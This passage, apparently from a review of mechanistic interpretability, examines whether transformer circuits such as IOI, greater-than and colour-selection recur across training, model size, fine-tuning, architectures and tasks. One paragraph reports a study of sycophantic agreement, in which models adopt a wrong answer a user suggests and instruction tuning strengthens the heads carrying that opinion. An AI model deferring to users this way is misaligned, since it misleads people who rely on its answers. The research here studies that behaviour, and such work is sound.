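A head of the right type might form in every model and still play no part in a given task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, therefore looked for whole circuits. They used the Pythia suite because its developers published 154 snapshots of each model over 300 billion tokens of training. They studied four tasks:

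- IOI.
- Greater-than, in which the model completes a date with a later year.
- Gendered pronouns, in which "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should lead to "he".
- Subject-verb agreement, in which "The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are" and not "is".

The researchers first tracked performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Almost all the models ended up about equally good at these simple tasks and learned them after a similar number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

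Tigges and colleagues then used EAP-IG, the gradient-based method for scoring edges, to find a circuit at each snapshot of models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-scoring edges that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They scored every head in the circuit with the tests described above and the copying test that Wang and colleagues had used for name movers, and added up the scores to get the total strength of each type of head.

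In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the models learned the greater-than task immediately afterwards. Successor heads, which also help with that task, appeared at around the same time. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on IOI. Copy-suppression heads developed over the same period, but their speed and strength varied more. This order suggests that a model can't do a task until the heads it relies on have formed, which would explain why making a model larger stops speeding up learning. But the evidence from timing is correlational, as it was for Olsson and colleagues' large models.

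Individual heads sometimes lost their function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, in layer 5, lost that function near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 was gaining it. Performance stayed steady throughout. A list of the circuit's heads made at 20 billion tokens would therefore have been wrong later in training.

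To find out whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues analysed the IOI circuit in detail in the 160-million-parameter model at the end of training. The circuit had the same three broad steps as in GPT-2 small. They then used path patching to measure how much of each step the expected types of head carried out. For the last step, for example, they divided the direct effect of the name movers and copy-suppression heads on the answer by the direct effect of all heads. They repeated these measurements at earlier snapshots, back to when the circuit first formed, and in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

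Once the circuit had formed, the share of each step that the expected heads accounted for stayed fairly level, at above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others. It did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed. This is reasonable evidence that the broad algorithm lasts through training and recurs at different sizes, but the test was lenient. A head could count as a name mover with a copying score of just over 10% if it also contributed to the answer, whereas the original name movers in GPT-2 small scored over 95%. Where the expected heads account for only a little over half of a step, the rest of that step could also change undetected.

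The algorithm also varied in some details. The larger models used duplicate-token heads, but the 160-million-parameter model did not. Copy-suppression heads had the same function in Pythia and GPT-2 small, but they helped with IOI only in Pythia, where they mostly lowered the logit of the repeated, wrong name. In GPT-2 small, they lowered the logit of the correct name.

A circuit's components were less stable than its algorithm. Tigges and colleagues measured the Jaccard overlap between each snapshot's circuit and earlier ones. Larger models generally had steadier circuits, but the gendered-pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training. Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and average number of circuit components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns, though these figures come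 from only a handful of model sizes. Tigges and colleagues think the extra heads mostly share existing roles instead of taking on more specialised ones. If so, researchers could use a small model's circuit to learn what kinds of head to look for in a large one, but not how many.

All of this evidence comes from the Pythia models, which share a design, a training recipe and a dataset, so their agreement doesn't show what would happen if any of those changed. The timing is especially hard to interpret because the models all saw the same mixture of text, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may learn first whatever is most often useful in their data. Every Pythia model also processes the same number of tokens per training step, so the results can't separate the effect of seeing more text from that of more updates to the weights. There is some evidence that induction heads don't depend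 on one particular dataset, because Olsson and colleagues saw the same sudden change in small models trained only on books.

The choice of tasks also limits these findings. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn, and they traced the algorithm over time only for IOI. A small model may have just one practical way to find the right name. A harder problem could allow several, and large models might then solve it in different ways. The researchers consider it very possible that complex tasks would show different trends.

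### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), by Tom Lieberum and colleagues, is an early attempt to study a circuit in a much larger language model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It examines how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, specifically how the model finds the letter that labels the correct answer once it has identified that answer's text. It does not try to explain how the model identifies the correct answer.

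Standard techniques still worked at this size. Lieberum and colleagues identified a small set of heads and MLP blocks that produce the answer by calculating each component's direct contribution to the logits, looking at attention patterns and patching activations. The set includes "correct letter" heads, which select the label. The researchers could compress the queries, keys and copied information in these heads into far fewer dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. The compressed queries and keys seemed to represent an item's position in a list. If so, a query for "the third item" would match the key at the letter C.

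If the heads used only an item's place in the list, replacing the labels A, B, C and D with four random letters should make no difference. When the researchers did this, place in the list explained only part of the heads' behaviour, so the heads must also use other information, possibly about the letters themselves. Finding the important components in a large model may therefore be much easier than working out what they compute. An explanation that fits one kind of prompt can be incomplete on other prompts, even for the same heads in the same model.

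### What fine-tuning changes

Pythia's snapshots come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers then usually train this base model further to follow instructions, match people's preferences or reason at length. Comparing circuits before and after this post-training is simpler than comparing models trained from two different seeds, because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights. Head 5 in layer 9 of one model therefore corresponds to head 5 in layer 9 of the other, although its function may have changed, as happened with some heads during Pythia's pretraining.

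*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of facts such as which object is in which box. Models fine-tuned on mathematics were much better at this than the original model, but they all used primarily the same circuit, which tracks the position of the right entity in the text. When the researchers ran only the components of the original model's circuit in a fine-tuned model, those components did better than the entire original model. At least for this ability, fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism, mainly by improving how it handled information about position.

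Several studies from 2026 reach similar conclusions about instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with 3 or 4 billion parameters. They tested how the models respond when a prompt contradicts something learned in training. A handful of attention heads determine whether the model follows the prompt or its training. The tuned models were much more likely to reject a brief false statement, but this difference disappeared when the same claim came in a coherent passage that offered evidence. Although tuning changed the models' behaviour, the researchers found that it preserved the circuit instead of rebuilding it. They argue that tools calibrated on a base model should therefore transfer directly to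 its tuned version.

Even when the same heads recur across models, their strengths can differ. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined why models go along with a wrong answer that a user has suggested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads that retrieve the right answer had almost the same effect before and after instruction tuning, but the early heads that carry the suggested opinion became stronger. The ten strongest of these in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the change because it selects the heads that ended up strongest. The overall trend among early heads was an increase of about a third. A tool calibrated to counteract these heads in the base model might still be too weak for the tuned one.

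An edge-level comparison also found that circuits partly persist through instruction tuning. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. It compared the top 5% of edges, ranked by EAP-IG, in base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama models. The two versions shared many of these edges, though slightly fewer than the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits shared within a single model. The ranking of individual edges differed between the base and tuned versions.

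How circuits change may depend on the type of post-training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which argues that post-training adjusts a mechanism from pretraining, cites work by Zhang and colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training rewards the good ones. They found that activations became stronger and spread over more of the network's edges. Changes were weaker or inconsistent after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, in which DPO left an ability from pretraining in place but the model learned to bypass it. A circuit may therefore survive post-training even if the model no longer shows the behaviour it supports, so finding the circuit intact would not tell a researcher whether the model still uses it.

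There is little evidence about circuits in models trained to reason at length. *CircuitProbe* (2026) reports that the "reasoning circuits" in DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are in the same positions as in the base architectures, and infers that they form in pretraining. These circuits are whole blocks of neighbouring layers that can improve performance when run twice. In Phi-4, for instance, repeating layers 6 to 11 raised a reasoning score by about 6%. But two models could benefit from repeating the same layers and still compute quite different things in them. *CircuitProbe* also describes the DeepSeek models as products of reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek made them by supervised training on text from its larger model R1, so they provide little evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a circuit.

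## Do models from different families solve a task in the same way?

The Pythia models differ in little except size, and a fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so it isn't very surprising that their circuits are alike. Models from different families are a harder test of universality. Studies that compare features or broad algorithms across families have mostly found similarities, while those that compare which components matter, or where they are, have mostly found differences.

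### Transformers and Mamba

Mamba is a language-model design with no attention heads. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Both were trained on the same dataset with the same tokenizer, so the comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of design.

A Mamba layer moves information between positions in two ways. A local convolution blends each token with the three before it, and a state, which is a memory of fixed size, carries information further. At each token the layer updates the state:

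hᵢ = F_a(cᵢ) ∘ hᵢ₋₁ + F_b(cᵢ).

Here cᵢ is the convolution's output, F_a determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, F_b determines what it adds, and ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication. An attention head can read from any earlier token, but a Mamba layer must store whatever it will need later.

Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's neurons, so the researchers compared features instead. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of both models, and ran the models on the same million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature i, they took its highest correlation with any Mamba feature j:

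ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, wⱼ),

where vᵢ and wⱼ list the two features' activations on every token. The average was 0.74. Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model don't find exactly the same features either, and their average was 0.81. For two seeds of Pythia it was 0.76, so changing the whole design lowered the average only slightly more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons, by contrast, hardly matched at all. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. RWKV, another design without standard attention, gave similar but slightly lower figures.

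The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds only to a particular punctuation mark. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Heap and colleagues showed that networks with random weights also have single-token features. This comparison had no random network as a baseline, so some of the agreement may come from the text and not from anything the models learned. Mamba also has more layers, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidate matches as it had in the second Pythia model and may have narrowed the gap a little. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, also found no systematic divergence between a Mamba model and a small Pythia model, but calls this support for universality preliminary.

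Two models can have matching features and still compute them differently, so Wang, Ge and colleagues also traced how Mamba predicts B after A B … A, the job of induction heads in a transformer. They used path patching, with a corrupted prompt that had another token in place of B:

1. They replaced the state just before the second A, one layer at a time. In layer 17 this lowered B's logit by 8 to 10. The next most important layer, layer 20, had a much weaker effect.
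2. They looked for the position at which information about B had entered that state. It was the token after B, while patching B's own position made almost no difference.
3. They patched what the convolution took in at that token, and found that it drew on both A and B.

At the token after B, the convolution blends A with B and layer 17 stores the pair, which the model retrieves when A appears again. A transformer also pairs each token with its predecessor and looks the pair up later, but it uses a previous-token head to store the pair at B's own position. The researchers conclude that both designs use the same algorithm. They base this on a qualitative comparison and haven't measured how similar the two circuits are.

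Mamba's delay of one position is puzzling because the convolution can already combine A and B when it reaches B. Wang, Ge and colleagues saw the same delay in IOI, where information about each name entered the state at the following token. They don't know what purpose it serves. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the same delay in a 370-million-parameter Mamba model. A researcher who knew the algorithm from transformers would know what to look for in Mamba, but would probably look one token too early.

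### Four tasks in three transformers

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, found much less agreement among three transformers of similar size: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks consists of 64 smaller networks, only eight of which process any given token, so the model uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. OLMo and OLMoE have similar training data, which differs from Pythia's.

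The tasks were IOI, greater-than, continuing an ordered list, and variable binding. In variable binding, a model reads something like "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in" and should answer "Paris".

Xu selected heads by where they attend, rather than by tracing circuits back from the output, and then removed them as a group by replacing their outputs with averages. For IOI, Xu used four groups: previous-token heads, induction heads, name movers and inhibition heads. A head counted as a name mover if it attended from the final position more to the right name than to the other name, and as an inhibition head if it did the reverse. For the remaining tasks, Xu selected task-specific heads that attend from the final position to the token that matters most, such as the starting year in greater-than. The main measure was how often the right answer was the model's top prediction.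 As a control, Xu removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, and repeated this ten times for the main task-specific groups.

Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE all gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on at least 99.6% of the 500 IOI prompts, but they depended on different heads. Removing the previous-token heads cut Pythia's accuracy from 90% to about 8% but raised OLMo's by 6 points. OLMo's accuracy fell most when its inhibition heads were removed, dropping 32 points, compared with an average of 7 for random sets of heads. OLMoE's fell most when its name movers were removed, dropping 18 points, compared with 0.5 for random sets. Removing the name movers from Pythia raised its accuracy by 7 points.

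The table lists the group whose removal did the most damage in each case, with the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | previous-token (−82) | inhibition (−32) | name mover (−18) |
| Greater-than | task-specific (−69) | none above 1 point | previous-token (−6) |
| Ordered lists | task-specific (−38) | task-specific (−81) | previous-token (−58) |
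| Variable binding | task-specific, after filtering (−16) | previous-token (−32) | previous-token (−38) |

The last Pythia entry needed filtering because the five heads Xu first selected lowered accuracy, which rose from 49% to 86% when they were removed. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, whatever it was, and only secondarily to the cities. Excluding such heads gave Xu a group that helped Pythia, but the same filter removed useful heads from OLMo. Xu therefore recommends removing heads one at a time as well as in groups.

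Xu counts no two of the twelve cells as having the same leading group with an effect of comparable size, but the standard is strict. Previous-token heads lead in five cells, and removing them on variable binding lowered OLMo's performance by 32 points and OLMoE's by 38, which many readers would call a match. Some of the other entries are weaker evidence than they appear. For example, OLMo's task-specific heads for ordered lists are all in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered performance by an average of 58 points.

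OLMoE relied most on previous-token heads in three of the four tasks, and Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models in general build more complex abilities on top of these heads. The idea is testable, but the evidence so far comes from one such model.

### Do different weak points mean different algorithms?

Xu concludes that researchers should work out the circuit afresh for each model. That seems right as practical advice, but the results don't show that the three models use different algorithms for IOI. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads, inhibition heads and name movers carry out successive steps of one circuit. If one model has a backup for the first step and another has a backup for the last, they will have different weak points even though they follow the same steps. Backup heads are why disabling the name movers did little harm in GPT-2 small. Pythia and OLMo also look more alike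 when one compares the same group of heads in both. Removing the inhibition heads lowered performance by 33 points in Pythia and 32 in OLMo.

One result suggests a real difference between Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads contribute to IOI by feeding induction heads. Removing the induction heads from Pythia 1B lowered its score by only one point, so its previous-token heads must matter for some other reason. They may help produce the answer in a different way, or removing them may damage the model more generally. The random controls could help distinguish these explanations, but Xu tabulates the ten draws only for the name movers and inhibition heads on IOI, not for the 82-point drop from removing previous-token heads.

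The choice of measure also affects the comparison. Top-prediction accuracy depends on whether the model expects a name at all, as well as on which name it prefers. OLMoE's initial accuracy was only 59%, mostly because it ranked other words above both names. Removing its previous-token heads raised accuracy by 26 points, perhaps by making a name more likely to come first. Removing its inhibition heads left accuracy almost unchanged but cut its preference for the right name by about three-quarters, from a logit difference of 3.95 to 0.95. Logit difference is the measure that researchers originally used for IOI. Xu recognises that the two measures can disagree and recommends reporting both.

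Xu incorrectly states that GPT-2 small cannot do IOI. In Xu's test, the model's top prediction was right only 13% of the time, and it preferred the right name to the wrong one 57% of the time. In the original study, Wang and colleagues found that it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time and gave that name an average probability of 49%. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) likewise counts 25,775 correct answers out of 26,000. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower figure, 79.7%, but that is still far from failure. Since 57% is close to guessing, Xu's test of GPT-2 was most likely faulty.

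This does not directly undermine the results for the other three models, but it led Xu to leave out the one model whose IOI circuit researchers already know in detail. Without a test on that model, it is unclear whether selecting heads by attention and removing them would recover the known circuit, or how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

Xu studied only one training run of each model, so the differences could also come from the random seed. A companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), gives some reason to suspect this for individual heads, because the induction circuit formed in different heads across six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model. But an induction circuit of three to six heads was necessary in every model Xu tested, including mixture-of-experts models. The models therefore seem to differ on tasks that combine several steps, not in the simple heads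 those steps use.

### Agreement below the level of heads

Looking for a few important heads may be the wrong approach in larger models. *Test, then Route* (2026) ranked the heads that carry the answer to IOI in Gemma-3-4B and found that the strongest recovered only 27% of the effect. Three of the top ten did not copy names. If many heads contribute, two models could distribute the computation differently across their heads and still compute the same thing.

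*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looked for directions in the residual stream instead, regardless of which heads wrote them. The method finds directions along which activations vary a lot and to which the answer is sensitive. The six models were three sizes of GPT-2, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B.

For IOI, all six models carried the answer through small sets of directions at two token positions. One set was at the repeated name, a quarter to halfway through the layers, and the other was at the final token, about three-quarters of the way through or later. Together, the two sets contained 16 to 143 directions, less than 5% of the residual stream's dimensions. Keeping only these directions at the two positions preserved the behaviour almost perfectly, and flipping them at either position reversed the answer. Removing them at both positions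 reduced performance most of the way to chance.

Schiffman then fitted a linear rule for how activity at the repeated name determines activity at the final token:

ẑ_E = z̄_E + A(z_S − z̄_S),

where z_S and z_E are the activities at the two positions along the chosen directions, the bars mark averages, and A is a matrix. After Schiffman swapped in the repeated name's activity from a matching prompt, a model's own matrix predicted 77% of the resulting change at the final token, on average. A matrix taken from another model, after a translation between the two models' directions, predicted 60%. With a scrambled translation, the figure was zero.

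Some of this agreement would appear in any models that solve the task. The prompts in each pair differ only in which name repeats, so information about the answer has to start at the repeated name and reach the final token. But the task doesn't require so few directions to be enough, or a matrix from one family to work fairly well in another. These results are good evidence that the models share an intermediate step, though they reveal little about how each model computes it.

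### Animacy and code

Two further studies compared families on less familiar material. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied whether a model predicts a person or a thing as the next word. "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" can be followed by an inanimate cause. These prompts have no single right answer, so they subtracted the average logit of more than 400 inanimate nouns from the average for a similar number of nouns for people. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit in each of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

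The circuits had a similar layout. In all four models, MLP blocks mattered more than attention heads. The first MLP block processed information about the verb but contributed little directly to the output, and later blocks pushed the prediction towards people or things. The heads attended to mostly the same places in both kinds of sentence, so the difference was in the information they moved. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges almost eliminated the behaviour in every model.

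The circuits' sizes were much less alike. Qwen needed only 1.74% of its edges to reach 85% faithfulness, while the other models needed between 7% and 13%. The circuits' accuracy on new sentences also varied. On passive sentences from another dataset, the circuits from GPT-2 and Llama were right more than 90% of the time and Gemma's 70%, but Qwen's was right only 33% of the time, although the full Qwen model reached 84%. On sentences that were nearly the same as the originals but had names as answers instead of common nouns, GPT-2's circuit did worst, at 69%, compared with 79% for Qwen's. The researchers derived each circuit from the sentence pairs that its own model had handled correctly, about half of the total, so the examples were not identical across models. That may explain some of the variation, but probably not a fourfold difference in size.

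Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two models for writing software, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 constructs in the programming language Python and 57 in Rust. For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote some prompts that used it and others in which the keyword appeared only in a comment, a piece of quoted text or a variable name. If A is the set of MLP units active on every prompt of the first kind, and B is the corresponding set for the second kind, then

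concept fraction = |A∖B| / |A|.

A high fraction means many of the units respond to the construct, not just to the word. Wilam calls these sets of units circuits, although they don't show how the units connect.

Largely the same constructs had high fractions in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, but the fractions peaked at different depths. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the peak was around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust. In DeepSeek, which has 32, it was at layers 6 and 7 for both languages. That is about two-thirds of the way through Qwen but only a fifth of the way through DeepSeek, so the number of layers can't explain the gap. If the gap is real, a probe or an edit designed for Qwen's best layer would probably be in the wrong place in DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the number of layers.

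There are reasons to be cautious about this gap. Wilam counted a unit as active if its activation exceeded 0.5 in magnitude, in both models and at every layer, although their activation scales may differ. For the six Python keywords that Wilam followed most closely, DeepSeek had almost no active units before layers 10 to 12, so its early peak may rest on very few units. Linear probes could distinguish a construct from its bare keyword with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the peak doesn't mark where the information first appears. Removing the selected units had the expected effect for four Python constructs in Qwen, including "import" and "while", but not for "break". Wilam did not run this test on DeepSeek, and acknowledges that comparing two models can't identify what causes their differences.

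### How to find the cause of the disagreement

Tigges and colleagues found the same broad algorithm for IOI in several sizes of Pythia, whereas Xu found different leading heads in each family. Shared training data may explain the difference, since all Pythia models learned from the same data. The close match between Pythia and Mamba features supports this, because those models also share their data. But similar data is not enough to produce agreement by Xu's standard, since OLMo and OLMoE have similar data and still depended on different heads for IOI.

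That standard is a second possible cause. Tigges and colleagues asked whether the expected types of head carried out most of each step, a test that many combinations of heads can pass. Xu asked which group's removal would harm a model most. Models can easily use the same steps but differ in which step is most vulnerable, just as networks that add on a circle can share a method but use different frequencies.

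The two studies also used different interventions. Tigges and colleagues used path patching, which keeps backup heads from responding. Xu removed heads, so the rest of the model could compensate. Two models with the same algorithm but different backups would therefore look alike under path patching but different under removal.

The easiest way to separate these causes is to try each method on the models studied with the other, which requires no new models. Researchers could apply path patching to Xu's three models on the same prompts and report logit differences as well as accuracy. If the expected heads carry out each step in all three, the disagreement came mainly from the measure. They could also apply Xu's removals to GPT-2 small and to several sizes and seeds of Pythia. If the leading group varies even among the Pythia models, a difference between two families is weak evidence that family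 matters. Wang, Ge and colleagues used this kind of baseline for features when they compared Mamba with a second seed of Pythia.

Separating the effects of data and design would require training new models, for example Pythia's design on OLMo's data and OLMo's design on Pythia's data, with several seeds of each. If the leading heads change with the data rather than the design, the data is responsible, and vice versa. The models could be fairly small, since even the 160-million-parameter Pythia model can do IOI.

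Researchers would still need to find out whether circuits that look different do the same job. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) proposes a method that could help. It trains a matrix to convert a circuit in one model into a predicted circuit in another, so that the predicted circuit reproduces the second model's behaviour. This allows one head in the first model to correspond to several in the second. However, a flexible enough matrix could produce a working circuit from almost any starting point. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the procedure with a circuit for an unrelated task, and count the models as sharing an algorithm only if the IOI circuit transfers clearly better.

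## Does the circuit for one task also serve others?

Understanding a circuit on one task can help explain how a model performs others, even if the circuit never transfers to another model. This is the case if the model reuses a few components across many tasks. If it handles every task separately, a complete set of circuits might be no easier to understand than the model itself. Researchers who compare tasks within one model don't have to match components between models, but it is hard to establish whether a component shared by two tasks does the same thing in both.

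### Indirect objects and coloured objects

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. In a typical question, the model reads that a green cup, a red ball and a brown leash are on a table, and must give the colour of the ball. A solved example comes first to show the model that the answer should be a colour. Both tasks require the model to pick one of several candidates in the prompt and copy it, although they look unrelated. GPT-2 small did poorly on Colored Objects, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads.

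They began by repeating the IOI analysis with path patching. GPT-2 Medium ranked the right name above the wrong one on all 1,000 prompts. Like the circuit in GPT-2 small, its circuit detects the repeated name, suppresses attention to it and copies the other name. One head, a negative name mover, worked differently from its counterparts in GPT-2 small. It attends to the repeated, wrong name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model, and it contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

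The colour circuit works as follows:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the object in the question, "ball", has appeared before.
2. Content-gatherer heads carry information about that object from the question to the final position.
3. Mover heads attend to the colours and copy one of them.

To test the middle step, the researchers prevented the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to what random guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers left accuracy at about 50%.

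The most important 2% of heads for each task came to 32 distinct heads, and 25 of these (78%) were important for both tasks. Of the other seven, four belonged only to the IOI circuit: the negative mover and three inhibition heads, which steer the movers away from a wrong answer. The remaining three were content gatherers, which steer the movers towards the right answer and belonged only to the colour circuit.

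For comparison, Merullo and colleagues traced circuits for the greater-than task and for naming capital cities. Only 17% to 25% of the components in those circuits also appeared in the IOI or Colored Objects circuits. The overlap is this low partly because they searched only for heads in the IOI and Colored Objects tasks, whereas MLP blocks make up half of the greater-than circuit and more than half of the capitals circuit. Among heads alone, the greater-than circuit shares three of its nine with IOI and four with Colored Objects, and the capitals circuit shares four of its seven with both. Some heads, mainly movers and induction heads, evidently contribute to tasks that have little in common.

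The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task's answer, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, several of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also copied what they attended to on the colour task. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks may share a step but rely most on different heads.

### Adjusting four heads

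GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. Replacing their output with that from another prompt slightly improved the model's logit difference, so their original output was slightly hurting performance.

Merullo and colleagues reasoned that these heads might do their usual job if they attended to the right words. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

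The researchers had to know the answer to do this, so 93.7% does not measure the model's unaided ability. Some improvement was also to be expected, because the negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Pointing it at the wrong answers should therefore help, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The three inhibition heads are more informative because they work mainly through the movers. Adjusting only these heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. As expected from the IOI circuit, the movers then attended less to the wrong colours, by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

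The intervention is stronger evidence than the 78% overlap. Overlap shows that a head matters for both tasks, but the head might do something different in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that heads used by several tasks often produce distinct outputs for each. The intervention tested whether inhibition heads control where the mover heads attend, as they do in the first task, when the candidates are colours. If they did not, redirecting them would not have changed where the mover heads attended. A useful further control would be to force other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours.

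A third task provides some further evidence. *Talking Heads* (2024) gave a model a list of objects and then a shuffled copy with one object missing, which the model had to supply. The inhibition heads were highly active on this task too.

### Sequences and string edits

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) compared tasks that are much more alike in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*. They had GPT-2 small continue sequences of numerals, number words or months, as in "Anna born in May. Tom born in June. Lucy born in July. Sam born in". For each type of sequence, they removed components one at a time and kept those needed to preserve 80% of the logit difference.

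All three circuits included a head that detects neighbouring members of a sequence, one that passes this information to the final position, and head 1 in layer 9, a successor head. They also relied heavily on the MLP block in layer 9. The model usually favoured the right answer only after that block, and removing it reduced performance by more than 90% on every task.

Lan and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks, with the remaining components disabled. The table shows the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remained.

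| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The numerals circuit continues month sequences better than the full model does, but the months circuit loses more than half of the performance on numerals. One likely reason is that the number-word circuit contains almost the whole numerals circuit plus some extra parts, while months need fewer parts. The IOI circuit fails on all three tasks, so a circuit that works on one task doesn't automatically work on others.

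Even the shared successor head may play different roles in different sequences. When the researchers multiplied its weights by the representation of a number, it usually promoted the next number. Given a month, it did not promote the next month, and its top outputs for "August" included "eighth" and "ninth". Yet removing it reduced performance on months by 43%, a larger drop than on either kind of number. Perhaps it supplies a position in the list, which the MLP block then converts into a month.

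In Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues found heads with similar attention patterns and tested whether arithmetic depends on the sequence circuits. Removing the roughly 80 to 90 heads in any of the circuits ruined at least 92% of the two-digit sums and subtractions they tried. Removing 100 random heads ruined 33% of the sums and 20% of the subtractions. They conclude that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. But the sequence circuits may instead contain heads that every task needs. Removing those would also do more damage than removing random heads, most of which are probably unimportant for any task. Checking whether removing the circuits also damages an unrelated ability, such as naming capitals, would help distinguish these explanations.

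In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) studied tasks whose relations to one another are known exactly. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten operations that edit a string of symbols. For example, "copy" turns A B C into A B C, "echo" gives A B C C, "repeat" gives A B C A B C, and "reverse" gives C B A. For each operation, they trained a mask that kept as few individual activations as possible while preserving the model's output.

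The circuits for echo, repeat and swap (which exchanges the first and last symbols) could also copy, but the copy circuit could not echo, repeat or swap. This makes sense if copying is one step of the other operations. Scores that average over a whole string can hide such failures. On swap, the copy circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for matching the full model, but only 0.01 at the positions where swapping and copying give different answers.

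Overlap between circuits poorly predicted how well they did on other tasks. Most pairs had a Jaccard overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift (which moves the first symbol to the end) overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but did worse on other tasks than most circuits.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do the echo task alone, but together they got 78% of the strings right. The swap and reverse circuits together got 33% right on shift. These gains may come partly from size, because the full model can already do all ten operations and a combined circuit contains more of that model than either circuit alone. They therefore don't establish that the model assembles complex operations from simpler ones. Adding as many random activations to the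 repeat circuit as the reverse circuit contributes would show how much of the gain on echo comes from size. Combining circuits also reduced accuracy in one case, where swap and reverse together reversed only 45% of strings correctly, compared with 96% for the reverse circuit alone.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani argue that these studies leave open whether two circuits share parts because the tasks share an algorithm or because every task needs those parts. They tested this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of science questions. They used five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

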